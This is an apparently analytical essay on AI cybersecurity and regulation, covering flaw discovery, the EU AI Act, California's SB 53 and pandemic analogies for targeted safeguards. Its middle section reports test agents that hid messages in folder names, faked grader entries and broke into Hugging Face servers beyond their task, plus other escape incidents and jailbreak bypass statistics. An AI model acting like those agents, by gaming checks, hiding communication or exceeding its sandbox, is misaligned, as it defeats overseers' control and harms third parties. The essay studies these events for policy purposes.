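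Finding flaws has gone well, but checking and repairing them looks slower. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic used Mythos to scan 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. People had checked roughly 8% of these by September, according to the security company Pixee's newsletter, leaving about 21,000 unconfirmed.

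The riskiest stage may be between writing a fix and installing it. Open-source projects develop in public, so attackers can use a fix to find the flaw. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Within ten minutes of posting a fix, Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains open-source software, saw strangers testing a web server for the flaw it repaired. Madhavapeddy had earlier asked Claude Fable to examine the code, but its safeguards blocked the request. DeepSeek V4-Pro then wrote a working exploit in under a minute from a vague description, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. The safeguard hindered the maintainer but would not have stopped anyone using DeepSeek's model. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) highlighted Madhavapeddy's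 conclusion that a rumour of a flaw may now be enough for an AI agent to find it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported that month. News of the flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's December postmortem. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation.

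Supporters of a head start can claim part of this as a success. Defenders found the flaws first, and five days after the fixes came out, nobody had reported a wave of attacks. But five days is a short time, and some attackers break in quietly and wait before doing damage.

The leak also shows how easily such an advantage can be lost. Keeping a model from attackers gives defenders time only while the flaws stay secret, and the many people involved in reporting, repair and testing must all keep that secret. After the leak, emergency measures by website owners probably mattered more than any restriction on AI, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for strengthening the targets of attacks.

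It is unclear whether the researchers had trusted access or used public models. If they used public models, attackers could have found the same flaws, and defenders were ahead because they looked first. The case would then be good evidence for using AI to audit important software, but it would not show that restricting AI helped.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most direct test of the head start given to Glasswing's partners will be possible once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws. Researchers could run that model on the versions of software the partners scanned in April and list the serious flaws it finds. They could then check how many of those flaws the makers had repaired, and how many users had installed the repairs, by the day the model was released. The head start will have worked if most users were protected by then.

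Glasswing's expansion also allows a rough comparison. About 50 organizations had the model from April and about 150 more joined from June, so researchers could check whether attacks through newly discovered flaws fell earlier in the first group. They should compare changes over time rather than totals, because Anthropic chose its first partners for their importance and attackers also favour important targets.

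To see where the delay is needed, investigators would want to know when a defender found each serious flaw, when the fix became public, when most users had installed it, and when the first attack came. If first attacks mostly come after the fix is public but before most users install it, faster updates would help more than tighter access. Searchlight Cyber, which sells early warnings, describes one flaw that attackers were exploiting within two days of the fix, and says its customers benefited from two days' notice. If first attacks mostly come before any defender knows of the flaw, restricting access for longer would be more useful.

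The head start only matters for attacks that need a model the attackers don't yet have, so it would also help to know what tools they used. Pixee's newsletter covered a week in September when attackers exploited a flaw in the online-shop software Magento a day before the flaw became public. Pixee judged that none of that week's main incidents had needed a frontier model.

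## Can the law draw the line by use or by computing power?

OpenAI and Anthropic write the rules for their own access schemes and can change them at any time. A law has to work for many companies over many years, so legislators need a test for high-risk AI that doesn't depend on one company's judgment. The European Union's AI Act uses two such tests. It sorts most AI systems by what they are for, and the largest general-purpose models by how much computation went into training them.

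### How the AI Act sorts uses

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), bans a small number of uses. For example, nobody may build a face database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, and employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

A larger group of uses is legal but high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and confirm that the system meets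 the rules before selling it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification under Annex III depends first on the provider's intended purpose. A system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, and adding a human reviewer doesn't take it off the list. Small differences in purpose can change the classification. For example, software that scores individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that scores companies from their financial statements is not.

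Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four limited jobs:

- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment
- prepare material for an assessment

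The exemption never applies to profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify and must document their reasons. According to Enzai, which sells AI governance software, the draft guidelines call for a narrow reading of all four conditions.

Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

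### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer sets up a general-purpose chatbot to read 300 applications and rank the candidates. The chatbot's maker sells it as an assistant for writing and research, so it was not high-risk when the employer bought it.

Annex III includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. By giving the chatbot this purpose, the employer has made it high-risk and become its provider under Article 25. Because ranking people by their work history is profiling, the exemption does not apply, even though a recruiter reads the ranking and makes the final choice.

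The employer might try to avoid the rules by splitting the task, with one tool extracting each candidate's skills, another scoring them and a third sorting the scores. Attackers also split tasks to get around AI safeguards. Splitting works less well against the law, because the guidelines treat connected parts that together influence a decision as a single system.

| What the employer does | Likely result under the Act |
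|---|---|
| Asks the chatbot to draft a job advertisement | Not high-risk |
| Converts all the applications into one format | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Ranks candidates, and a recruiter decides | High-risk |
| Ranks candidates and automatically rejects the bottom half | High-risk |
| Scores candidates' emotions in video interviews | Banned |

The employer now has duties that it may be unable to meet. It cannot inspect the chatbot's training data and may not know how often the model ranks equally good candidates differently. The Act normally requires the original provider to help, but not if that provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A chatbot company can avoid this duty by excluding those uses in its terms, although Enzai notes that the exclusion has no effect if the company's marketing contradicts it. A careful employer would probably buy a tool designed for recruitment.

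A recruiter who pastes ten applications into a chatbot one afternoon may also have changed the chatbot's purpose, but regulators are unlikely to find out. The Act's use-based rules work best against organized, repeated use that leaves records.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to this employer. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with the AI Omnibus, a law that entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems on the Annex III list now have until December 2, 2027. Those in regulated products have until August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

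The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready to assess systems. A use-based law needs a lot of both standards and assessment capacity, because a hiring tool, a border-control tool and a water-supply tool can each fail in different ways. Until the rules apply, rejected applicants must rely on existing discrimination and data protection law. Systems already in use by the deadline may also escape the new duties unless their design later changes significantly.

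### Why general-purpose models needed different rules

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate AI almost entirely by use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its underlying model had no single intended purpose, since it could help with hiring, homework, medical questions and computer attacks. Lawmakers could have left such a model unregulated until somebody put it to a high-risk use, or treated it as high-risk from the start because it could be used that way.

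In December 2022, EU governments proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the developers of the underlying models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, preferring codes of conduct. The compromise reached that December created two levels of duty, which depend on the model rather than its use.

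All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

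The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations, such as one multiplication). But a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify models below that threshold as having systemic risk because of their abilities or number of users.

### What a computing threshold catches and misses

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training computation. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

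operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per word fragment × word fragments in the training text

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion word fragments. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the EU's threshold.

A computing threshold is attractive to regulators because developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training begins, and nobody has to guess how people will use the model. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. A small firm that builds a scheduling tool will not come near it.

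The estimate is a much weaker guide to what the model can do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model also released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each word fragment. It was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's figure. DeepSeek nevertheless reported better results than Llama on most of its tests.

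The computation needed to reach a given level of language ability also falls over time. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that it halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations when the EU agreed on its threshold would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later. A fixed threshold then misses models as capable as those it was meant to catch, and it continues to cover old models after much better ones have become common.

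Distillation creates a similar gap, since the small model does not have to repeat the large model's training. The Act counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, but its recitals do not mention the computation used to train the model that generated the data. The rules can also miss modified models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation, which for Llama 3.1 would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The Llama 2 experiment showed that removing a model's safety training can take far less.

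Developers can also improve what a model can achieve after training by letting it reason for longer or running many copies of it together, but none of this computation counts towards the threshold.

### California's version

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also uses training computation but sets the line at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the EU's. Llama 3.1 falls between the two lines. Most of SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company that trained an extremely capable model would face lighter duties.

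| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Can regulators add a model below the line? | Yes | No, but a state agency can recommend changes to the law |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| Models used only inside the company | Disputed | Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk |
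| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 covers a narrower range of harms than the European definition of systemic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The European definition has no such minimum and includes effects on fundamental rights.

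California's SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company has not released. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. It is still unclear whether the AI Act covers internal use, and the question became urgent in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

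OpenAI was running what it calls "routine testing" of its models' ability to attack computer systems. In a test called ExploitGym, each AI agent received software with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve hidden data, or a "flag". The agents ran in isolated environments, with no customers involved. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The main model was an internal prototype OpenAI did not plan to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol.

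Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way around this found that they could leave messages for one another by hiding text in folder names in a service that supplied software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

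The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They mistakenly believed that the automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool it. One agent assigned work to the others. METR found that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained successfully faked entries, though only on a small scale.

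About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked, and METR thinks this mattered more to them than stealing answers. They used accidentally published login credentials and flaws they found in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production server workers and download four private code repositories. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined anyway.

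OpenAI had received warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from the same kind of test, but the staff on duty decided the run did not need to stop. On July 5 the company took the compromised package service offline, and it resumed testing two days later. OpenAI did not notice the activity behind the Hugging Face attack until July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

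Two METR researchers and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records and warned that these agents were often unreliable, so the percentages are approximate. OpenAI's account matches METR's on the main events.

The break-in shows how a low-risk label can make a deployment more dangerous. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the attack. It had removed some of them because the deployment was only a test, and the isolation meant to replace them failed. The agents also achieved things together that METR thinks none could have achieved alone. A threshold based on training computation cannot measure what agents can do together.

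Anthropic disclosed a similar case, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many incidents companies missed or how many test runs went well.

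### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. On a plain reading, this exemption covers the prototype, which OpenAI was testing and did not intend to release. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers made this argument in October.

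One possible reply is that the exemption for work before a model reaches the market would be hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already made that model available in the EU. Another is that the Act requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape does not fit this definition well, even though it involved Hugging Face's real servers.

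A separate exemption covers AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo, writing before the break-in, thinks this exemption is narrow. The Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and Pistillo uses the EU's chemicals law to interpret the difference. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would count as scientific research, but improving a company's next product would not. OpenAI's tests fall somewhere between the two. They measure danger but also inform product decisions, and an experiment with tens of thousands of agents is not small.

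Pistillo also argues that a company puts a system into service when its own staff start using it for their work, even if no customer ever uses it. That reading could bring many unreleased models under the Act, but it would help less in this case because testing a model is not the same as using it for work.

The exemption is sensible because developers need to run dangerous-capability tests with safeguards off, and a company that had to satisfy every rule for a finished product might test less. But a duty to contain the test would not stop anyone from running it. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens already work under containment rules.

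### The Commission's investigations

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies until August 2, 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Later that month it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on October 9 to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models.

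OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and formally requested more. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any EU-based organizations.

By December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it might open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. OpenAI could also object that the break-in happened three weeks before the Commission's enforcement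 powers began.

California instead sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. Nobody was hurt, so the break-in falls outside most of SB 53's categories of critical incident. It may fit one category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents faked some of their records, and ExploitGym tested their hacking, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Whether the faked records show a materially higher catastrophic risk is much more debatable.

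### Where sorting by use works well

Supporters of use-based rules can accept all of this and still defend those rules for most of what the AI Act covers. A model that unfairly favours some candidates does no harm until an employer relies on it to reject people, so a rule about hiring applies where the harm occurs. The law firm Freshfields finds the same pattern across the Commission's examples, in which AI counts as high-risk when it materially influences people's access to things such as jobs, education, credit or benefits.

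Computing power would be a poor guide to these harms. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down applications containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. A system like that needs a tiny fraction of the computation that a modern language model needs, so no plausible threshold would be low enough to cover it, while a much larger model might treat the same applicants fairly.

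The use is also relatively easy to identify in these cases. The employer knows it is recruiting, applicants know they applied, and a regulator can compare the system's rankings with the applications. As with spam, the harm is roughly proportional to the number of mistakes, and people the rule fails to protect can still complain or sue.

The EU's newest ban applies this approach to a harm caused by the output itself. The Omnibus prohibits AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Developers can still build and sell image generators, but not ones intended for this material, or ones that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. They therefore have to look for foreseeable misuse and correct it. Users break the rule only if they deliberately use a system to make such images.

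A similar rule could have covered OpenAI's tests. Running agents that can attack computers, with their safeguards off, is itself a use, and the law could require strong isolation, constant monitoring and a way to stop the run. The people who wrote the Act chose to exempt research, but use-based law does not require that exemption. Regulators would still have to decide which models are capable enough to need these precautions, since the same test of a weak model is harmless. They could use training computation to choose which models to examine first, then test those models' actual abilities to decide which need the precautions.

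## How far the pandemic comparison carries over to AI

The evidence on targeted controls from Covid-19 helps with AI only where the two problems work in the same way.

### What carries over

In Glasgow's first wave, most people who died of Covid-19 were at moderate risk and not on the shielding list, because the moderate-risk group was 13 times as large as the shielded group. A rule that covers a short list of the most dangerous AI models, subjects or users can miss most of the harm for the same reason. This is more likely with fraud, which almost anyone can attempt, than with weapons that need rare skills and materials.

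High-risk people often caught the virus from the partners, carers and nurses they depended on. Trusted AI users also depend on outsiders. A security firm hires contractors, reports to clients and keeps its passwords on another company's system, and a restricted capability can leak accidentally through any of these. AI companies have an advantage over health officials because they can record every request and cut off an account within minutes, whereas officials could not see who was visiting a high-risk person.

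Partial protection also helped. Filipe and colleagues estimated that shielding cut deaths among people on the list by 23% while lockdowns held down infection around them. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* (Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 97 studies of British measures. In one model it covered, shielding older people worked best in combination with other measures. In another, shielding the over-60s with no other measures led to about 4.5 times as many deaths as a prolonged lockdown. By analogy, an AI safeguard that stops only some misuse may be well worth having alongside other defences but a poor replacement for them.

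However, the evidence behind this lesson is weak. Of the 97 studies, 85 were modelling exercises, and Ashcroft and colleagues had low certainty even about the benefits of lockdown. Governments mostly introduced several measures together, so it is hard to say what each one achieved. AI companies also combine refusal training, classifiers and identity checks, so they will have the same difficulty unless they plan the evaluation in advance, as Ashcroft and colleagues recommend for future pandemics. For example, a company could introduce a new check for a random half of its accounts and compare the two halves.

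### Possible victims and possible wrongdoers

Access tiers differ from shielding because they set apart people who might do harm, rather than people who might be harmed. Shielding is therefore closer to protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets, which Kapoor and Narayanan favour. A hospital that disconnects its machines from the internet is doing something like staying at home, and it can't do this for long without disrupting its work. Repairing its software is more like vaccination, because the hospital can then carry on as usual.

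The shielding record is better evidence about strengthening the defenses of potential targets than about restricting users. It suggests that a government can protect some vulnerable organizations considerably but will overlook many others. It also suggests that a list can serve a purpose its makers did not plan for. Britain's health service used the shielding list to decide whom to vaccinate first, and software makers and governments could use a list of critical organizations to decide where to send urgent fixes.

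Access tiers are closer to isolating the infected, since both restrict people who might harm others. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when isolating people with symptoms can end an outbreak without further measures. Suppose that each infected person would infect *R* others, that a share *h* of this transmission comes from people without symptoms, and that isolation prevents a share *e* of the rest. Each infected person then infects, on average:

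*R* × [1 − *e* × (1 − *h*)]

The outbreak shrinks if the result is below 1. Even perfect isolation (*e* = 1) works only if each person infects, on average, fewer than one other before showing symptoms (*R* × *h* < 1).

Fraser and colleagues estimated that *h*, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms, was below 11% for SARS in 2003 and between 30% and 50% for pandemic influenza. If *R* is 3 and isolation is 90% effective, each case infects about 0.6 others when *h* is 11%, so the disease dies out, but about 1.4 others when *h* is 40%, so it keeps spreading. Demers, Fagan and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*, also found that spread before symptoms made Covid-19-like diseases harder to control.

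Banning malicious AI users works when they can be detected before they do much harm. That is usually possible with a fraudster who has to send thousands of messages, but it may not be with someone who needs one answer about a pathogen. Malicious users also try to look legitimate, while infected people have little reason to hide.

Better detection also changes who goes undetected. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* found that, early in the pandemic, officials became better at isolating people with symptoms, so people with few symptoms probably caused a growing share of the remaining infections. Similarly, if an AI company gets better at catching clumsy attackers, careful ones will cause a growing share of the remaining misuse, and the company's past bans will be a poor guide to it.

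Contact tracing falls between isolating known cases and restricting everyone. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* describes controls on observed cases as efficient but often insufficient, and controls on the whole population as the most likely to succeed but costly. Tracing directs effort to the people most likely to be infected without knowing it. Similarly, when an AI company bans an account, it can examine other accounts that share its payment card or send the same unusual prompts.

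Contact tracing has to be fast. The systematic review *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* suggests that officials had two to three days after a person developed symptoms to isolate them and quarantine at least 80% of their contacts. These figures come mainly from models, because the observational evidence was of very low certainty. An AI company can search its own records in minutes, but it cannot see the accounts its users hold with other companies.

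### Attackers plan, and copies last

Attackers trying to misuse AI study the rules and pick the weakest one. A virus spreads wherever people meet, and although it can evolve to escape immunity, as Omicron did, it does not do so deliberately. Because attackers adapt on purpose, Anderljung and Hazell think that some controls work better when their details are secret. They point out that speed cameras are much less effective when drivers know where they are. But when an AI company will not describe a safeguard, outside researchers cannot easily test it.

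Because attackers plan, they can also be deterred, unlike a virus. A criminal may give up if a safeguard adds weeks of work or raises the chance of arrest. In this respect, the pandemic comparison understates how well controls on users can work.

The pandemic comparison is too optimistic about recovery. People who catch a virus usually gain some immunity, so an epidemic leaves fewer people to infect as it spreads. Publishing a model's weights does not make later misuse less likely. Toh and Jain describe how people modify a released model, merge it with others, connect it to tools and upload the results, until the original developer no longer knows what versions exist or who is using them. The closest equivalent to immunity is fixing software flaws, but defenders have to do that themselves.

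### How much leakage is tolerable?

If each attempt to get past a control has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

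A safeguard that fails on average once in a thousand attempts is more likely than not to fail at least once over a thousand attempts. The formula closely resembles the one for shielded people's exposure, since in both cases a single failure among many encounters is enough. But shielded people tried to keep the number of encounters, *n*, small, while an attacker can make it as large as time and money allow.

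How much a control's failures matter depends on the harm. Suppose criminals make 1,000 fraud attempts, each of which would cost the victim $5,000. A control that blocks 90% of the attempts cuts the loss from $5 million to $500,000, because the harm is proportional to the number that succeed. Banks can refund many of the remaining victims. In the United States, cardholders can dispute unauthorized charges above $50, and Anderljung and Hazell note that this gives banks a reason to invest in security.

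Spam is an even clearer case. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in filtering. Filters that let through one spam message in 300 keep email usable, but they would not protect people if a single message could be fatal.

An engineered pathogen that spreads between people may be a danger of that kind, because one release could cause most of the harm that a hundred would. An imperfect control can still be useful against it. If ten people a year make serious attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the yearly chance of a disaster is 9.6%. A safeguard that stops nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed reduces it to 1.0%, which is almost as large a proportional reduction as in the fraud example.

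The same safeguard achieves almost nothing if 10,000 people try, because at least one success is practically certain without it and still more than 99.9% likely with it. When one success is enough to cause the harm, an imperfect control helps most if attempts are rare and usually fail, and hardly helps if they are common and easy. This is a reason to introduce such controls before a capability becomes widespread. Even a low yearly risk adds up, since 1% a year comes to almost 10% over a decade.

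### When attempts are not independent

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate *p* from tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some limit. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

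The developer first estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time, with and without an unprotected model. It then pays skilled testers to get past the safeguards and measures how long each harmful request takes them. It adds this extra time to the novice's project, so an attempt that would have taken two months might now take six, and many people would give up. The yearly risk is the number of attempts multiplied by their average chance of success and by the damage a success would do. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model gives the model's contribution.

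The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false. The most important exception is a universal jailbreak, a method anyone can copy that gets past the safeguards for any question. If one skilled person finds one, every novice could use it.

A shared bypass that developers might dismiss as unlikely can roughly double the risk. Suppose that 100 people make an attempt each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that there is a 10% chance of a shared bypass that raises everyone's chance to 5%. The chance of at least one success is 9.5% in a year without the bypass and over 99% in a year with it, which makes the overall chance about 18.5%.

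Using the average chance per attempt would instead overstate the risk of at least one success. The average in this example is 0.59%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would give a 45% chance of at least one success. The true figure is lower because successes cluster in the bad years. This clustering doesn't change the average loss from fraud, since the expected number of successes is 0.59 either way, but it makes a large difference to the expected harm from a pathogen, because a second success in a bad year adds little to the harm of the first.

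Attackers who learn from their failures are more dangerous than either calculation implies. If the chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is above 99%, compared with 9.5% without learning. OpenAI's agents pooled what they learned by leaving each other messages during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

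Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing after release, pay people for the jailbreaks they find, and repair the safeguards within a month of a warning sign. In their simulation, which used illustrative numbers, the risk crossed the acceptable limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests could cause great harm. Like isolating people with symptoms, their approach fails if the damage comes before the warning.

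Safeguards can also fail together. Many developers rely on defence in depth, or several layers of protection that can each stop an attack. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that if two layers each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time.

The layers are unlikely to be independent, since a prompt clever enough to fool one may well fool another. For two layers that each fail with probability *q*, and whose failures have correlation *c*, the chance that both fail is:

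*q*² + *c* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven layers in which failures were positively correlated in all fifteen measurable pairs, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. If each layer failed 10% of the time, both layers in a pair would fail together between 3.7% and nearly 8% of the time. The second layer would still help, but by much less than the tenfold improvement expected if failures were independent.

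Nobody knows whether the strongest commercial safeguards fail together this often. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) explains that the method works only if researchers can make each layer fail sometimes. One safeguard in its tests blocked 96% of attacks, which left too few failures to compare with the other safeguards' failures. Developers should therefore be most careful about multiplying failure rates when each rate is very low, because they then have the least evidence that the layers are independent.

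### Capability, user and use controls compared with a model-wide control

The three kinds of targeted control reduce different parts of the calculation. A capability control, such as a classifier, mainly lowers *p*. Identity checks and bans lower *n*. Rules about use and protection for possible targets lower the damage from a successful attack or the chance that an attacker can turn an AI's answer into harm.

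Safeguards that block most attempts and bans on accounts that keep trying work much better together than their separate effects suggest. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and unlimited retries has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. If the company bans the account after 20 attempts, the chance is 2%. The ban works only if the attacker can't easily open another account, which identity checks help prevent. Neither bans nor identity checks matter if an equally capable open-weight model is available.

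For steady harms, one targeted control may be enough, and a model-wide control is rarely justified. Anderljung and Hazell use the example of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a personalized message that appears to come from someone the victim trusts. Such a message can look much like an ordinary marketing email, so stopping a model from writing it would also hinder a lot of legitimate work. They would instead investigate users who keep making suspicious requests. The EU's rules on hiring software also suit this kind of harm, and withdrawing a whole model to prevent unfair rankings of job applicants would be disproportionate.

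Use-based rules are a poor defence against a pathogen because they would usually take effect after somebody had used the model's answer. Controls on what a model can do or who can use it can act earlier. Removing virology from the training data burdens virologists but is far less disruptive than withdrawing the model. A ban on publishing weights falls between a targeted control and a model-wide one, because it stops everyone from downloading the model, whatever their purpose, but still lets them use it on the developer's servers. The main losses are the benefits that Toh and Jain attribute to open weights, including private use, independent auditing and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect.

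Experts' forecasts give a rough idea of what such a combination could achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity of the yearly chance, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for one year | The same risk over ten years |
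|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The ten-year figures are calculated from the yearly ones and assume that nothing else changes. The safeguards in the last row include protection against jailbreaks and a requirement to keep the weights of the most advanced models closed. The forecast is therefore evidence for using targeted and general measures together, but doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

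These estimates help weigh a complete ban on such models. With the safeguards in place, AI still adds about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, that added risk would cause an average of 100 deaths a year, or a loss of $1 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. People probably get much more value than that from the best models, so a ban would not be worthwhile on these numbers. If the epidemic killed 10 million, the average would be 10,000 deaths a year, or $100 billion, and the case for a ban would be far stronger. Without any safeguards, AI would add about 0.95 points, and the yearly losses in both cases would be more than nine times as large.

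The answer therefore depends heavily on the size of the worst epidemic, the number experts are least able to estimate. The forecasts are also uncertain. Most of the experts expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

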